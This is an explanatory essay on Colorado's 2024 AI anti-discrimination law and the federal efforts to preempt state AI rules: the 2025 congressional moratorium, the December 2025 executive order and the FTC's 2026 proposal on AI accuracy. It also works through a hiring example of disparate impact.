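# Colorado's AI Act in the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

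## What Colorado's law required and how Washington can override a state law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205) was the first broad law in any US state against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024. It covered companies that build or use AI to help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It never took effect because the legislature postponed it and Polis then signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026 (CBS News, 2026). Before it was replaced, members of Congress and President Donald Trump had targeted it, and it had become the standard example for people who want the federal government to override state AI rules. The federal government had no general AI law to replace those rules. Lattof (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan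 staff, noted in January 2026 that no federal legislation regulating AI had yet passed.

### Which systems and companies the law covered

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) puts duties on developers and deployers doing business in the state. Developers are those who make or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers are those who use a "high-risk" system.

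The law defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. The Colorado Technology Association, an industry group, complained in a letter obtained by The Colorado Sun (2024) that this could describe all software. That is a reasonable worry about the definition, but most of the law's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision materially affects whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what terms. Spreadsheets, spell-checkers and video games are not high-risk unless somebody uses them to make such decisions.

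To be a "substantial factor," the system's output only has to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, so a company could not avoid the law just by having a manager approve the software's ranking.

The legislature also made exceptions for some companies and AI systems that other regulators already oversaw. Insurers subject to Colorado's rules for insurance algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose supervisors examine their AI under equivalent standards. Most systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, were exempt. These provisions avoided some of the most obvious conflicts with federal regulation.

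### What developers and deployers had to do

Both groups had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. As in negligence law, the standard applied to a company's conduct, so an imperfect result was not necessarily a breach. A company that met the law's specific requirements got a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the state would have to prove otherwise.

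The specific requirements for developers were mostly paperwork. They had to give deployers documents that summarized the training data, described the system's known limitations and intended uses, and explained how they had tested it for discrimination. They also had to post a public statement about their high-risk systems and how they managed the risks. If a developer learned that its system had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days. The law did not require anyone to disclose trade secrets.

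An employer with 200 staff that bought software to rank job applicants would be a deployer under Colorado's law. It would first need a written risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would then have to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its input data, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk. It would have to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification.

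The law required an employer to tell each applicant, before making a decision, that an AI system would play a part in it. If the employer turned someone down, it had to explain the principal reasons, how far the system contributed, what type of data the system processed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If the employer discovered that the software had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

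An employer with fewer than 50 staff could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if it did not train the system on its own data and met a few other conditions. It still had to give applicants the notices, the reasons and the appeal.

The Technology Association objected that people could appeal any decision they disliked "simply because it was adverse". The law's text supports this, since the right to appeal depends on an adverse decision and not on any sign of discrimination. The counterargument is that a rejected applicant usually cannot know whether discrimination played a part until somebody explains the decision. Not all of industry opposed the law. Workday, which sells human resources software, called it "a critical first step".

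Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which barred private lawsuits under its provisions. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law. The penalty section, reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, sets a maximum of $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly, and treats each affected consumer or transaction as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify 500 applicants could therefore in theory have faced $10 million in penalties. The employer would have had a defense if it found and fixed the problem through its own testing or review while following a recognized risk framework. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were "very weak".

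### The definition that later disputes turn on

The act defines algorithmic discrimination as "any condition in which the use of an artificial intelligence system results in ..." because of an actual or perceived protected trait. The traits include race, sex, age, religion, disability, genetic information and limited proficiency in English.

Differential treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Differential impact, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a rule or system that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a résumé screener that marks down long gaps in employment may reject more women than men if more of the women took time off to raise children, even though it does not use an applicant's sex.

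How much of this the law covered depends on the word "unlawful", which modifies both "treatment" and "impact". On the natural reading, a gap in outcomes counts only if another state or federal law already forbids it. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* went further than the text, describing the standard as one under which statistical patterns of inequity are enough to qualify as legal discrimination. But the legislature did not list the other laws it had in mind, and because the act never took effect, no enforcement case settled the point, so a cautious company might well have watched its statistics anyway.

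The definition also has exceptions. One covers a company's testing of its own system for bias. Another, which critics would later quote far more often, covers offering, licensing or using a system for the "sole purpose" of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The act permits such uses but does not require them. The exception is also narrower than it can look when quoted. It easily covers software that finds places to advertise a job so that more veterans apply, but it does not obviously cover software that picks whom to hire from among the applicants, since by then the pool already exists.

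### A reluctant signature and a delay

Polis told legislators in a letter that he signed the law "with reservations". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank hostile to the law, remarked in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* that the letter read more like a veto notice. Polis objected to the law's treatment of disparate impact. He wrote that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent", and he urged the legislature to reconsider that before the law took effect. He did not mention that the word "unlawful" limits which results the law covers. He also objected to a "complex compliance regime" and to state regulation "in a patchwork across the country". Supporters of federal override later adopted the word "patchwork".

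He then asked Congress to step in. Polis wanted "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". Governors rarely ask Washington to displace a law they have just signed, which helps explain why the letter became useful to supporters of preemption. But Polis also wrote that the bill's guardrails, limitations and long lead time were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today". According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), he wanted the legislature to amend the law in line with the evidence if no federal approach arrived. Polis was asking for federal consumer protection to replace the state's, so his letter is weaker support for having no rules at all.

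The sponsors had also worried about a patchwork of state laws. Colorado Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez and Connecticut state senator James Maroney had drafted identical bills that other states or Congress could copy. Connecticut's governor threatened to veto Maroney's bill as Colorado's neared its final votes, and Rodriguez went ahead alone.

A bill to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025. That August, Polis put the issue before a special session held mainly to address a $750 million state budget shortfall. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a deal between consumer advocates and the tech industry seemed close on a Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez then gave up on broader changes and sought only a delay. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moves the law's date from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026 and leaves its duties unchanged.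 It passed the House 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. Nearly all the votes against it came from Democrats, a group of whom opposed any delay. Polis signed it on August 28.

### How Washington can act against a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Lawyers call it preemption when a valid federal law displaces a state law. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes the forms preemption takes.

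The plainest form of preemption is express preemption, in which Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law, for example by barring states from enforcing their AI laws. Congress can also add a savings clause, which protects certain kinds of state law from the statute's reach (Duke University, 2022). Much of the bargaining over any preemption bill is likely to be about what goes into that clause.

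Preemption can also be implied, meaning that courts infer it from a federal law's structure and purpose. They may do so when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room in the field, when a company cannot physically obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve, such as a uniform national system. Obstacle preemption is the most flexible of these, but it still requires a federal law that the state law obstructs. Without a federal AI statute, anyone arguing implied preemption against Colorado had to find the conflict in an older law written for another purpose.

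A federal agency might be able to fill that gap, since an agency rule can preempt state law if it has the force of law and Congress clearly delegated the power to make it. But it is doubtful that any agency has such power over AI. In *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, Sehgal (2026) argued that Congress has given the Federal Communications Commission no clear authority over AI development. Sehgal also thought the Federal Trade Commission's power to police unfair and deceptive business practices would probably not preempt a state AI law unless the law required companies to do something unfair or deceptive.

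Unlike preemption, a condition on a federal grant leaves the state's law in force, and companies still have to obey it. The state's legislature decides whether to repeal the law or give up the money, though a state with a budget shortfall may feel it has little choice.

A president cannot override a state law alone. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* explains that preemption has to come from a statute or from an agency rule that Congress has authorized. An executive order directs the executive branch, so it can tell the Justice Department to sue, agencies to write rules, and departments to look for grant conditions. Until one of those efforts succeeds, companies are still bound by the state law. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* says that Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws gave the Justice Department no new powers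 and made state requirements no easier to challenge.

The Justice Department or a company can argue in court that a state law violates the Constitution itself. People often lump this together with preemption because in both cases a federal court can block a state law. A preemption claim depends on Congress, or an agency acting for it, having displaced the state's rule. A constitutional challenge is a claim that the state had no power to make the rule in the first place, so it can succeed even if Congress has never legislated on the subject. The law might compel speech in breach of the First Amendment, deny people equal protection, or place too heavy a burden on commerce between states.

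If a federal statute preempts Colorado's law, Congress can restore the state's power by amending that statute, but it cannot use an ordinary statute to overrule a court ruling that the law violates free speech. Such a ruling would also make similar laws in other states vulnerable. Because the First Amendment binds Congress too, the ruling could limit what the national standard Polis asked for can require.

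## The 2025 attempt in Congress to freeze state AI laws

A federal statute was the most direct way to override Colorado's law, and House Republicans tried to pass one in May 2025. They put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Its supporters, with some help from Colorado's governor, had used the state as a warning.

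### What the House text would have done to Colorado's law

The provision the House passed, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems entered into interstate commerce". The text names no state, but lawyers and lobbyists named states it would affect. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), for example, listed Colorado among five states whose existing laws the moratorium would preempt.

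The definitions show why Colorado belonged on that list. An automated decision system was any computational process, based on AI, statistics or data analytics, that issues "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The output also had to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This closely matches what SB 24-205 regulated. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, produces a score that influences who gets an interview. Under the freeze, Colorado could not have enforced the employer's duty to assess that software or to tell applicants about it. Industry critics had called Colorado's definition of AI too broad, but the House definition was also broad, as it had to be to cover every state's rules.

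Neither of the provision's two exceptions would have covered SB 24-205. One protected rules that carry criminal penalties, and Colorado's penalties were civil. The other protected some laws that treat AI like any comparable technology. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* cited a general consumer protection law against deception as an example. SB 24-205 did not qualify because it imposed duties specific to AI.

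The second exception was also narrower than its supporters suggested. The text joins its conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them, and the first was that the law's primary purpose and effect be to help AI get deployed or adopted. No ordinary civil rights statute has that purpose. A court might well have held that such a statute does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception, but companies could have litigated the question.

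The moratorium would have left SB 24-205 in place but unenforceable, because it would have banned state enforcement and only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the act. The state's older discrimination laws would probably have survived, but applicants would have lost the act's notices and explanations, which might have told them that they had a claim under those older laws.

### From a one-vote win in the House to 99–1 in the Senate

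The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 29–24 in mid-May, after Democrats tried to remove it, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The full House passed the budget bill 215–214 on May 22. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the words about interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties were late additions.

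The bill was moving through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps non-budget provisions out of such bills, and the office of Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, predicted that the rule would block the moratorium. Senate Republicans got around the rule by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the rewritten version, according to Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*.

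On paper, that rewrite would have let Colorado keep enforcing its law if it gave up the money. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, still counted SB 24-205 among the laws the moratorium would block. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) also listed laws that Republicans liked, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from imitation by AI, and Montana's and Arizona's laws against deepfakes in elections. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republicans valued their own states' rules and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk.

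Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman and the moratorium's main backer in the Senate. It would have cut the freeze to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Critics replied that even the exempted laws would lose protection if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not mention discrimination in hiring or lending, the subject of Colorado's law.

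The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that senators voted at 4:24 that morning on Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. The vote did not decide the fate of Colorado's law or whether Congress should ever override state AI rules. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. He also opposed the budget bill, which passed later that day 51–50.

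The 99–1 vote is good evidence that senators would not defend a freeze on state AI laws with no federal rules behind it, but much weaker evidence of how they would vote on preemption that came with such rules. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, and he had certainly not changed his mind about state AI laws. Once the compromise had collapsed, voting to keep the moratorium would have been little more than a gesture. Blackburn objected to the order of the steps, saying in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* that Congress cannot block the states until it passes "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work on a new federal framework.

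### How supporters used Colorado

A House subcommittee had taken up the moratorium on May 21, the day before the House vote. The transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), records two main arguments about Colorado: that the state had copied Europe and that its own governor regretted the law.

Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce made the first argument, naming Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia as states with AI proposals that "echo Europe's approach", meaning the European Union's AI Act. The comparison has some merit for Colorado. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*, which is more sympathetic to the states, also calls the Colorado law reminiscent of the EU's, since both put special duties on "high-risk" systems. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group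 critical of the industry, went too far in Colorado's case by telling the subcommittee that European and state laws "have nothing in common".

But Heather's specific complaints about Europe apply poorly to Colorado's act. He objected to fines of up to 7 percent of a company's global sales and to forced disclosure of sensitive business information. Colorado set its penalties in dollars per violation and protected trade secrets.

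Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, asked Heather what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather offered an estimate of 330,000 euros for complying with one element of the EU act, but said he did not know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law, the subcommittee's leading example, because nobody was enforcing it yet.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told the subcommittee that Polis had criticized the "complex compliance regime" in his own law, had called for a special session to fix it, and had endorsed a federal moratorium. The first and third claims are accurate, but the claim about a special session is an overstatement. According to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*, Polis said a special session was one place to change the law, and later said he would not call one for that purpose alone.

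Evans also invoked the governor, reading out three criticisms of the law and saying he agreed with them before revealing that the words were Polis's. All three came from the 2024 signing letter, in which Polis also explained why he was willing to sign. Evans had voted against the bill as a state legislator. He wrongly said Colorado was the first state to enact a law regulating AI. By Cantwell's dates, Utah's AI disclosure law took effect on May 1, 2024, more than two weeks before Polis signed SB 24-205.

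The hearing record also lists a letter of the same date from the Adams County Regional Economic Partnership and other signatories to Colorado's congressional delegation. Business groups in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and New York wrote to their own delegations.

### What Polis and other Coloradans wanted

Polis supported overriding his own state's law, but the House bill did not meet his terms. His spokeswoman told KUNC that he favored preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out", with the aim of a national solution that included consumer protections. His office added that the pause would ideally be shorter than ten years.

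The House provision would have lasted the full ten years without requiring Congress to write any protections in the meantime. Thierer could fairly cite Polis as a Democrat who backed a moratorium, but he was less fair in more or less presenting him as someone who thought consumers needed no AI rules when he went on to argue that existing laws already gave regulators "many enforcement tools".

Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general and also a Democrat, would have had to enforce SB 24-205. He did not much like the law either and wanted the legislature to delay it. But he and 39 other attorneys general signed a bipartisan letter against the moratorium, and he called a ten-year ban on state action "a huge mistake".

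Weiser explained his reasons more fully in late 2025, when Congress was again considering broad preemption. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he conceded that state laws risked creating a "patchwork quilt of obligations" and gave the costs of Colorado's own law as an example. He would accept preemption if Congress passed strong federal rules and let state attorneys general enforce them. Without such rules, he thought a moratorium would leave people exposed to harms that were already happening. He argued that a state that passes a bad law should improve it.

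Polis and Weiser both wanted a national standard and both thought SB 24-205 needed work, but they disagreed about what should happen while everyone waited for Congress. Polis was willing to suspend state law first and trust Congress to act within a few years, while Weiser wanted to see the federal rules before giving anything up. Congress's record on data privacy supports Weiser's position. At the May hearing, Democrats pointed out that the same committee had spent years on a bipartisan privacy bill that never passed.

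Representative Brianna Titone, one of the Colorado law's main sponsors, called the moratorium "crazy". She argued that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments other states and Congress can learn from. Colorado's law is an awkward example for both sides. The state was reconsidering the law before it took effect, which looks like a failure. But postponing and rewriting a law before anyone has to obey it is also a way for a legislature to correct its mistakes, and a federal freeze would have removed most of the reason to do so.

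### Was there a patchwork in 2025?

In mid-2025, neither SB 24-205 nor any comparable state law was in force. Cantwell's summary gives four examples of state laws that govern AI directly, not counting bans on rent-setting software. Two were California transparency laws due to take effect in January 2026, and a third was Colorado's. Only the fourth, Utah's, was in effect, and it mostly required businesses to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI.

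Supporters of the moratorium, including Heather, Thierer and Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, told the hearing that there were more than 1,000 AI bills in the states. But companies do not have to comply with a bill unless it becomes law. Kak added that about half of the proposals concerned deepfakes, which have little to do with how a bank or an employer makes decisions.

The argument is stronger when it is based on the privacy laws of the 17 states named in Cantwell's own list, which let people opt out of automated profiling and require companies to assess its risks. Those rules are narrower than Colorado's, but a company that scores people nationwide would have to keep track of them.

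Marc Bhargava, an investor at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, told the hearing that he had founded a digital-asset company and struggled against larger rivals because he lacked the lawyers to check each state's rules. His account is firsthand evidence of how differing state rules can burden a small firm, but those rules were not AI laws.

Companies also have to prepare before a law takes effect, and Congress may find it easier to prevent a patchwork of state laws than to undo one. This seems to me the best case for acting in 2025. But it relies on a forecast, and the evidence from Colorado was mixed, since the plan for matching laws in other states had already stalled in Connecticut. Nobody at the hearing could point to a company caught between Colorado's law and another like it.

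Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed the moratorium, agreed at the hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers. But she objected that a freeze would give Congress another reason to put off acting.

### The 2026 drafts

A year later, after Trump had tried to act against state AI laws by executive order, Trahan sponsored preemption herself. On June 4, 2026, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have imposed federal safety rules on the largest developers, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations, and preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

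The draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It did not cover laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

Polis had signed the replacement for SB 24-205 the month before, so the 2024 law can serve only as a test case for the draft. Most of the law would have survived because the draft did not touch rules on the use of AI, such as requirements that employers assess their hiring software, notify applicants and hear appeals.

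It is harder to tell whether the draft would preempt the developer's duties. SB 24-205 made developers summarize their training data for the companies that bought their systems. This seems similar to a California law requiring public summaries of training data, which Trahan's office said the draft would preempt. But Colorado's duty applied to high-risk systems, and the draft mentioned only models. A developer's duty to report discrimination found after a sale would be less likely to be preempted, since it arises after deployment. The duty to use reasonable care against discrimination could be preempted or survive, because a developer might meet it partly by changing how it trains a model.

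State legislators saw the same problem and warned in a letter that the clause could reach laws against developing AI "in a way that discriminates against workers or homebuyers", according to excerpts in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). More than 200 of them, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to drop preemption from the plan, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also questioned where development ends and deployment begins.

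The sponsors introduced part of the plan as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, after narrowing its preemption of state law, according to Capitol Releases. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform standards for audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk at the companies building the most advanced models. The bill probably wouldn't preempt a law like Colorado's, which covers a different subject, discrimination in hiring or lending.

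Congress did not pass a preemption law before the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. They take control in January 2027 and plan many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). A freeze on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, like the one proposed in 2025, now has very little chance of passing. A federal standard that displaces some state laws is still possible, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Democrats who want strong national rules therefore need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of each chamber will override him, and he needs Democratic votes to preempt the states.

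## The December 2025 executive order and the claim that Colorado's law forces false results

After the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, its backers tried and failed to add it to a defense spending bill, as Moriarty recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). President Trump then acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot displace a state law, so Trump told federal departments to look for ways to displace state laws. He singled out only Colorado's.

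### One missing word

Trump complained in the executive order that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" as companies try to prevent "differential treatment or impact" between groups.

Trump's quotation omits the first word of the statute's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Under the full phrase, a gap in outcomes between groups probably counts only if it breaks some other discrimination law. The shortened version seems to forbid any such gap, so a company whose software was accurate could comply only by changing what the software reports.

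Trump could have argued more carefully that companies unsure which gaps were unlawful might treat all of them as legal risks. He had to hedge his claim with "may" because SB 24-205, signed almost 19 months earlier, had not taken effect, and nobody could point to an output it had changed.

Governor Polis had objected to the law's treatment of disparate impact. Trump went further by suggesting that the law would make software give wrong answers.

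The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". SB 24-205 doesn't fit neatly into either group, since most of its specific requirements were about transparency.

### A worked example

Whether the law would have forced false results depends on what a company would have had to change. Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a typing job and passes 400 of the men and 240 of the women. Women then pass at 60% of the men's rate, but the employer cannot tell from this gap alone whether the scores are wrong.

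Suppose an employer's software estimates typing speed from résumés and marks people down for gaps in employment. The employer then gives every applicant a typing test and finds that 400 women meet its standard, including the 240 the software had passed. The software has wrongly rejected 160 women, and correcting it would make the results more accurate. Reasonable care could well have required that correction, since the employer knows about an error that disadvantages women.

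Errors of this kind do occur. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, co-signed the Massachusetts Attorney General's (2026) comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which cited a news report on genetic risk scores that were less accurate for patients who were not white. Developers had trained the scores on large but racially uniform data.

Suppose instead that the scores are right, and that 400 men and 240 women can type at least 80 words a minute. The employer chose 80 as its cutoff, but the job may need only 60. If 700 men and 600 women can type that fast, lowering the cutoff to 60 for everyone would raise the women's pass rate to 86% of the men's without changing anybody's score. The dispute is then about what the job requires. Under federal employment law, an employer can generally defend a test with a disparate impact by showing that the test is job-related and necessary. Reasonable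 care might therefore have required this employer to justify its cutoff or lower it. If the job did need 80 words a minute, the gap would probably have been lawful and the employer could have kept the cutoff.

The vendor would produce the result Trump described by adding points to the women's scores until 400 of them passed. The software would then report that 160 women type 80 words a minute when they do not. It is very hard to read SB 24-205 as requiring this, and a company that did it to comply with the act would probably violate it. Adding points because an applicant is a woman is differential treatment by sex, which the act's definition also covers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 separately bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so the treatment would also be unlawful. SB 24-205's exception for expanding an applicant pool would not obviously help, since these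 women are already in the pool.

### The administration's best reply

The administration's strongest argument is about incentives. In a later FTC document quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the commissioners predicted that a company worried about liability might "suppress accuracy" in favor of goals such as "so-called 'equity'", and then hide that it had done so.

This is plausible. An employer that sees pass rates of 40% and 24% may not know what causes the gap, and finding out costs money. With a maximum penalty of $20,000 for each affected person, 160 rejected women could in theory cost it $3.2 million. It might just ask the vendor to close the gap. The vendor could do this without openly adding points, by dropping or reweighting whatever inputs correlate with sex until the pass rates converged. If one of those inputs really helped predict who could do the job,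 the software's predictions would get worse, and few people outside the company would notice.

Consumer advocates dispute the claim that fairness reduces accuracy. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy, contrary to more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems. The example of the wrongly rejected typists shows how correcting bias can improve accuracy. But it does not always do so, and the state attorneys general went too far when they told the FTC that none of the changes companies make to comply with discrimination law reduces accuracy.

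Still, SB 24-205 gave companies an easier way to protect themselves than distorting their results. They could earn the presumption of reasonable care by meeting the law's specific requirements, none of which set a target for pass rates. Rejected men could also have sued under older laws if a company secretly favored women. The law might have tempted some companies to distort results, but "force" overstates its effect.

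The argument also applies to federal law. Federal courts have held employers liable for disparate impact since the 1970s, so employers nationwide already had the incentive that Trump warned about. The administration is consistent, because it objects to disparate impact in federal law too. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the change, reports that the FTC dropped disparate impact in August 2026. Someone who accepts disparate impact liability in general needs another reason to reject it in Colorado's AI law.

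### What the order set in motion

Trump gave Attorney General Pam Bondi 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. She set it up on January 9, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Colorado was an obvious candidate, given what Trump had just written about false results.

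Several of the order's other steps depended on that list. States on it would lose the part of their remaining federal broadband money that was not meant for building networks. The Federal Communications Commission had to start considering a national AI disclosure standard within 90 days of the list's publication. Trump also told agencies to see whether they could withhold other discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless those states agreed not to enforce those laws while they received the money. For Colorado, this would have worked much like the broadband condition that the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove.

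Commerce missed its March 11 deadline, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the department still had not published the list. Without it, Commerce had made no official finding against Colorado, and the state could not lose broadband money for being on it. Also on April 24, without waiting for the list, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against SB 24-205. The order allowed this because the task force could challenge laws that Commerce had not identified.

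The White House produced the legislative proposal that Trump had requested. The law firm Proskauer (2026) dates it to March 20 and advises employers to keep complying with state law in the meantime. Trump had told the drafters not to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. He did not exempt rules for private employers and lenders, which made up much of SB 24-205.

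### How the FTC turned accuracy into a legal theory

Trump had also given the FTC 90 days to explain when federal consumer protection law preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the deadline, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

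The theory starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and mattered to the consumer's decisions. The commissioners argue that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to produce the best output they can. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, they cited xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving its customers. The theory is about deliberate design choices, so ordinary mistakes, or "hallucinations", do not count on their own.

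By the same reasoning, the commissioners think that a company that secretly steers its system to comply with a state law may still be deceiving people, and that the state law is no defense.

By then Polis had signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law with a narrower one. The commissioners described the 2024 law as requiring companies to "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts in various contexts", as quoted by the law firm Steptoe. Like Trump's description, theirs omits the word "unlawful". It also omits the standard of reasonable care. In a footnote quoted by PPC Land, they acknowledged that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Their main worry about the new law, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is that AI companies could be liable when customers use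 their products to discriminate.

Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, replies that the replacement made existing civil rights laws the standard for bias. If so, the FTC has even less reason to think that Colorado requires equal results for their own sake.

Other critics of Colorado have also confused the two laws. The libertarian Cato Institute told the FTC that SB 26-189 had faced delays and lawsuits because of its "disparate impact" standard. The delays were to SB 24-205, before SB 26-189 existed.

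### Could a company obey both Colorado and the FTC?

The commissioners concede that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. They claim instead that federal law impliedly preempts a state law "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". As Moriarty points out, they avoid saying that any particular state law conflicts with the FTC Act. The FTC (2026) went further in its press release, mentioning Colorado's law and then applying the same words to "such a law".

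The best argument against a conflict is in the proposal itself, under which a company can avoid deception by telling people, clearly and prominently, that its system pursues goals they would not otherwise expect. A line buried in the terms of service would probably not be enough. But a vendor that adjusted its hiring software to comply with Colorado's law could satisfy both governments by telling the employer about the adjustment.

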